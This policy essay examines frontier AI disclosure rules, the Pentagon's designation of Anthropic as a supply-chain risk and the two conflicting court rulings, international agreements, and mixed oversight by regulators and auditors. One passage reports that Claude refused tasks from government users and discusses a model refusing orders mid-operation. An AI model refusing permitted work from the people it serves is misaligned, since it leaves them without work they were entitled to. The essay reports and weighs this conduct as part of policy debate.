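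California can reasonably reply that SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own procedures and doesn't specify which risks they must call unacceptable. It can also argue that SB 53 concerns mass deaths and cyberattacks, while the earlier laws partly concerned what people could lawfully say online. A court might therefore treat SB 53 more like a safety rule for a chemical plant, but this will remain uncertain until a company brings a case.

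The closest case so far concerns AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, largely because xAI hadn't shown that the summary would reveal a particular secret.

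SB 53 is harder to challenge on trade secret grounds because it lets companies redact their secrets from anything they publish. Confidential reporting also weakens such challenges. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company had a property right in secret data it had given to a regulator, and that the government might owe compensation if it broke a promise to keep the data confidential. Legislatures can therefore probably require more detail in reports to officials than in public documents, but a government that promises secrecy and later publishes the reports may have to compensate the companies.

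## Who should set the rules

California, New York and the European Union have turned some voluntary disclosure into legal duties, while the White House still relies mostly on promises and private pressure. The case for government rules has four premises:

1. A company that discloses a danger bears most of the cost, while others get most of the benefit.
2. Competition penalises a company that discloses alone.
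3. Only law can compel a company that doesn't want to disclose.
4. A public authority answers to the people at risk.

### Objections to the four premises

OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach led a prime minister to rebuke the company publicly, while the benefit went to the Australian agency, which could then repair its portal. Disclosure does sometimes benefit the company, as when Anthropic got worldwide publicity by announcing that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous. But publicity helps a company only when the danger is impressive rather than embarrassing, so the first premise holds best for accidents and weak safeguards.

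An example with invented numbers shows how competition adds to the problem. Two companies have each had a near miss. Publishing an account of it costs a company $10 million in lost business and saves its competitor $15 million, because the competitor can avoid the same failure. If both publish, each is $5 million better off than if neither did. But each company saves $10 million by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. A rule requiring both to publish would benefit them, even before counting the gain to the public.

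Companies could solve this by agreement, as six of them tried in September with the Joint Commitment. But an agreement that every company must sign can be no stricter than the most reluctant one will accept, and the companies disagree. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A harder objection to national law is that it leaves foreign competitors free to disclose nothing. Confidential reports mostly avoid this problem because those competitors can't read them.

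Law is also slow. No legislature could act as fast as the Commerce Department, which got Claude Fable 5 switched off in about 90 minutes. A statute can cope with rapid change if it sets a general duty and lets a regulator revise the details, as New York's law allows. Investors can also press a company to be frank. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it did so in a filing that securities law requires, so the example mostly supports the third premise.

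Small developers would find compliance harder. If reporting cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20% at one earning $10 million. Legislatures have dealt with this by exempting companies with low revenue from most duties. But a well-funded company that kept its best model for its own research might sell almost nothing, and would then be exempt from the duties to report on internal use in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover such a company, because it uses computing power and training costs instead of revenue to decide who is covered.

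A public authority may be accountable to the people at risk but lack the expertise to understand the risk. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien relay a colleague's warning that government evaluators alone may not keep pace with new models. O'Brien adds that the government hires and clears experts too slowly for a crisis, and suggests a reserve of specialists who already have security clearance. Companies know more, which is a good reason to consult them about how to test a model for sabotage, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide whether a regulator should be told the result.

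Another weakness of the fourth premise is that an authority answers mainly to its own voters, and people in Australia's Medicare system can't vote in California.

### Three separate decisions

Someone has to decide what a company must disclose, who may see it, and who may use a model the company withholds from the public. Anthropic made all three decisions for Claude Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 covered only who could use the model, and the White House's request about British testing concerned who could examine a model.

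A legislature is well placed to decide what companies must disclose. The decision depends largely on how much risk people should have to bear without knowing about it, which is a political question. A published law also lets every developer read the same rule.

Deciding who may see a report requires knowledge of espionage, and the list of readers may have to change quickly. A regulator advised by the security agencies could manage the list better than a legislature. But the law should guarantee access for legislative committees, because a regulator with full control of the list could leave out the people who are supposed to supervise it.

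Deciding who gets access to a withheld model depends on details that the developer knows best, such as how easily users can get around its safeguards, but a developer might favour its customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 gives no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network might then qualify because it provides emergency care, whether or not the developer knew anyone there. Access alone wouldn't be enough for many hospitals, which have tight budgets and small security teams. Rosen and O’Brien quote a colleague who thinks hospitals would also need tools that fit their work and skilled people to install them.

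### Comparing the possible rule-setters

| | Companies | Executive branch | Legislature with an independent regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Know their own models best | Strong on hacking and spying, uneven elsewhere | Depends on the regulator's budget and hiring | Depends on what members share |
| Incentives | Gain from hiding weaknesses | May put politics or military needs first | Face voters, but also lobbyists | Members protect their own companies |
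| Power to compel | None over competitors | Fast, but often on doubtful legal grounds | Strong within its territory | None unless members pass laws |
| Ability to keep secrets | Mixed record | Most experience, but a prime target for spies | A new regulator would have to build it | Weak, because rival states are members |
| Accountability | To boards and investors | To voters and courts, less so when rules are secret | To voters and courts, under published rules | Indirect, through governments |
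| Reach across borders | Wherever they operate, for their own models | Mainly domestic companies and exports | Companies that do business in its territory | Potentially worldwide |

Of the candidates to set the rules, companies have the worst incentives and an international body has the least power. It is harder to choose between the executive and an independent regulator. The executive has more security expertise today, but an independent regulator could hire some of the same people. Either would attract spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service also sees in the president's order.

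The executive's main advantage is that it can act quickly and adapt to each case. That flexibility could also let officials punish a company they dislike, a concern that has come up in court in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

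On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to drop those as well. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

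The designation relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

#### Two conflicting rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The only written justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude during an operation. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Dario Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

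On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, and that the company had received a fair chance to respond. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the majority's evidence. Anthropic had always argued publicly for limits on AI, yet the Pentagon hired it in 2025, was still negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when the talks failed.

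The wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict. The law before Judge Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. But the courts also disagreed about whether the same events violated the Constitution, which the difference in wording can't fully explain.

#### The security argument

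The Pentagon had a serious concern, because a commander can't have a model refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and the appeals court noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions, which would be unworkable in combat. Elected governments should decide how armies fight, within the law, and Amodei publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the government.

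These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But they don't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military, which Lin found the Pentagon had no authority to do. One set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

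#### Whether officials punished the company

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. This suggests he mainly wanted to force the company to agree. The majority's timeline makes it plausible that he was punishing Anthropic for its refusal rather than its criticism. But that distinction matters little to another company deciding whether to resist an official, because either way Anthropic faced a far heavier penalty than the loss of one contract.

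The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to deal with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that a contractor could now count as a risk merely for enforcing restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

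The dispute could affect what companies disclose, even though it wasn't about disclosure. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's accounts of the restrictions it builds into Claude, which gives other companies a reason to describe theirs less fully. Michael, who called Anthropic hostile in a memo, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the companies' safety commitments. A company in conflict with the Pentagon might hesitate to give that task force an unflattering report.

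So far, the dispute hasn't stopped Anthropic from sharing information. Judge Lin's ruling records that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before giving any outsider access, which the April announcement had left unclear. It kept working with those agencies while suing the Pentagon. But Anthropic is rich enough to fight two lawsuits, and a smaller company might be more cautious.

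The two courts also differed on whether to protect Anthropic while the cases continued. Judge Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month after the designation. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the other law, and it ruled against Anthropic almost seven months after the designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said in late November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

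The case is a strong reason not to give one department power over both a company's contracts and its safety reports. It is a much weaker reason to oppose government rules in general, because a published law with fixed penalties would leave officials less room to do what Hegseth did.

### International rules

No single country's rules can protect everyone an AI model might harm. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

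The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it, and a promise without a deadline might not have required faster notice. The Paris Call could still be useful if the signatories set up a working channel for alerts, because OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public.

The United Nations has more members but no agreed rules yet. On 23 November its Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework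 within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must be accountable, as they are in aviation and medicine (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Two UN bodies could help: a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence, and a forum where all countries can discuss AI governance.

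Common test methods could help even if governments don't trust each other with secrets. If Britain and the United States used the same test for hacking ability, Britain could interpret an American result without access to the model. It would still need some assurance that the Americans had reported the result honestly. Poorer countries would also need computers to run their own tests, and participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips for this.

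A UN regulator with power over companies is much less likely. The United States asked companies to withhold new models from a close ally until it had tested them, so it would be very unlikely to give the same models to a body that included China. China would have similar worries about sharing its own companies' models. Even the one-year timetable looks slow, because AI time horizons would grow about tenfold before the framework was ready if they continued to double every 3.6 months.

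An international agreement is better suited to incident alerts and test methods than to confidential reports on unreleased models. Countries could share alerts without revealing how anyone built a model, and the agreement could start with whichever governments were willing.

### Combining the rule-setters

A country could use a mixed system in which the legislature sets the duties and penalties, a regulator receives the reports, and independent auditors check them inside the companies. The regulator would choose the auditors and could pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no company could drop an auditor who criticised it.

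The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the government makes the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money because they work under agreements that restrict outside business. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, but the extra step would take time.

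However, many of these centres depend on the Pentagon, which would choose the assessors. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that such a centre would be neutral about a company the Pentagon had excluded. A civilian regulator could avoid this problem by appointing at least one assessor without defence funding.

Adding a second check improves the chance of catching a misleading report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator spots 40% of misleading reports and an auditor spots 50%. If they make different mistakes, then

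chance that at least one spots it = 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%.

The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same data from the company, because a false figure could mislead both. Auditors therefore need to collect some evidence themselves.

More readers also increase the risk of leaks. If each of four organisations with the reports had an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%. A regulator could limit this risk by letting legislators and auditors read the most sensitive pages in a secure room without taking copies.

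Besides a right to be notified, legislative committees would need the power to demand evidence, and expert staff who could assess it. The law behind Hegseth's designation required him to explain it to congressional committees, and he sent them letters. According to Judge Lin, the letters didn't describe what less drastic measures he had considered, although the law allowed a designation only if none was reasonably available.

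The executive would still need a way to act within hours if a model became dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders, which are temporary and can be challenged in court, are a good template. To prevent a repeat of the dispute over Claude, the law could also bar officials from using safety reports in decisions about government contracts, unless a report showed that the product itself was unsafe for the job.

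This system would be slower and more expensive than leaving disclosure to the companies. It would also depend on Congress, which has not passed even a basic reporting law for frontier AI. In the meantime, states can require reports from companies that do business there, but they can't give an auditor access to a laboratory in China.
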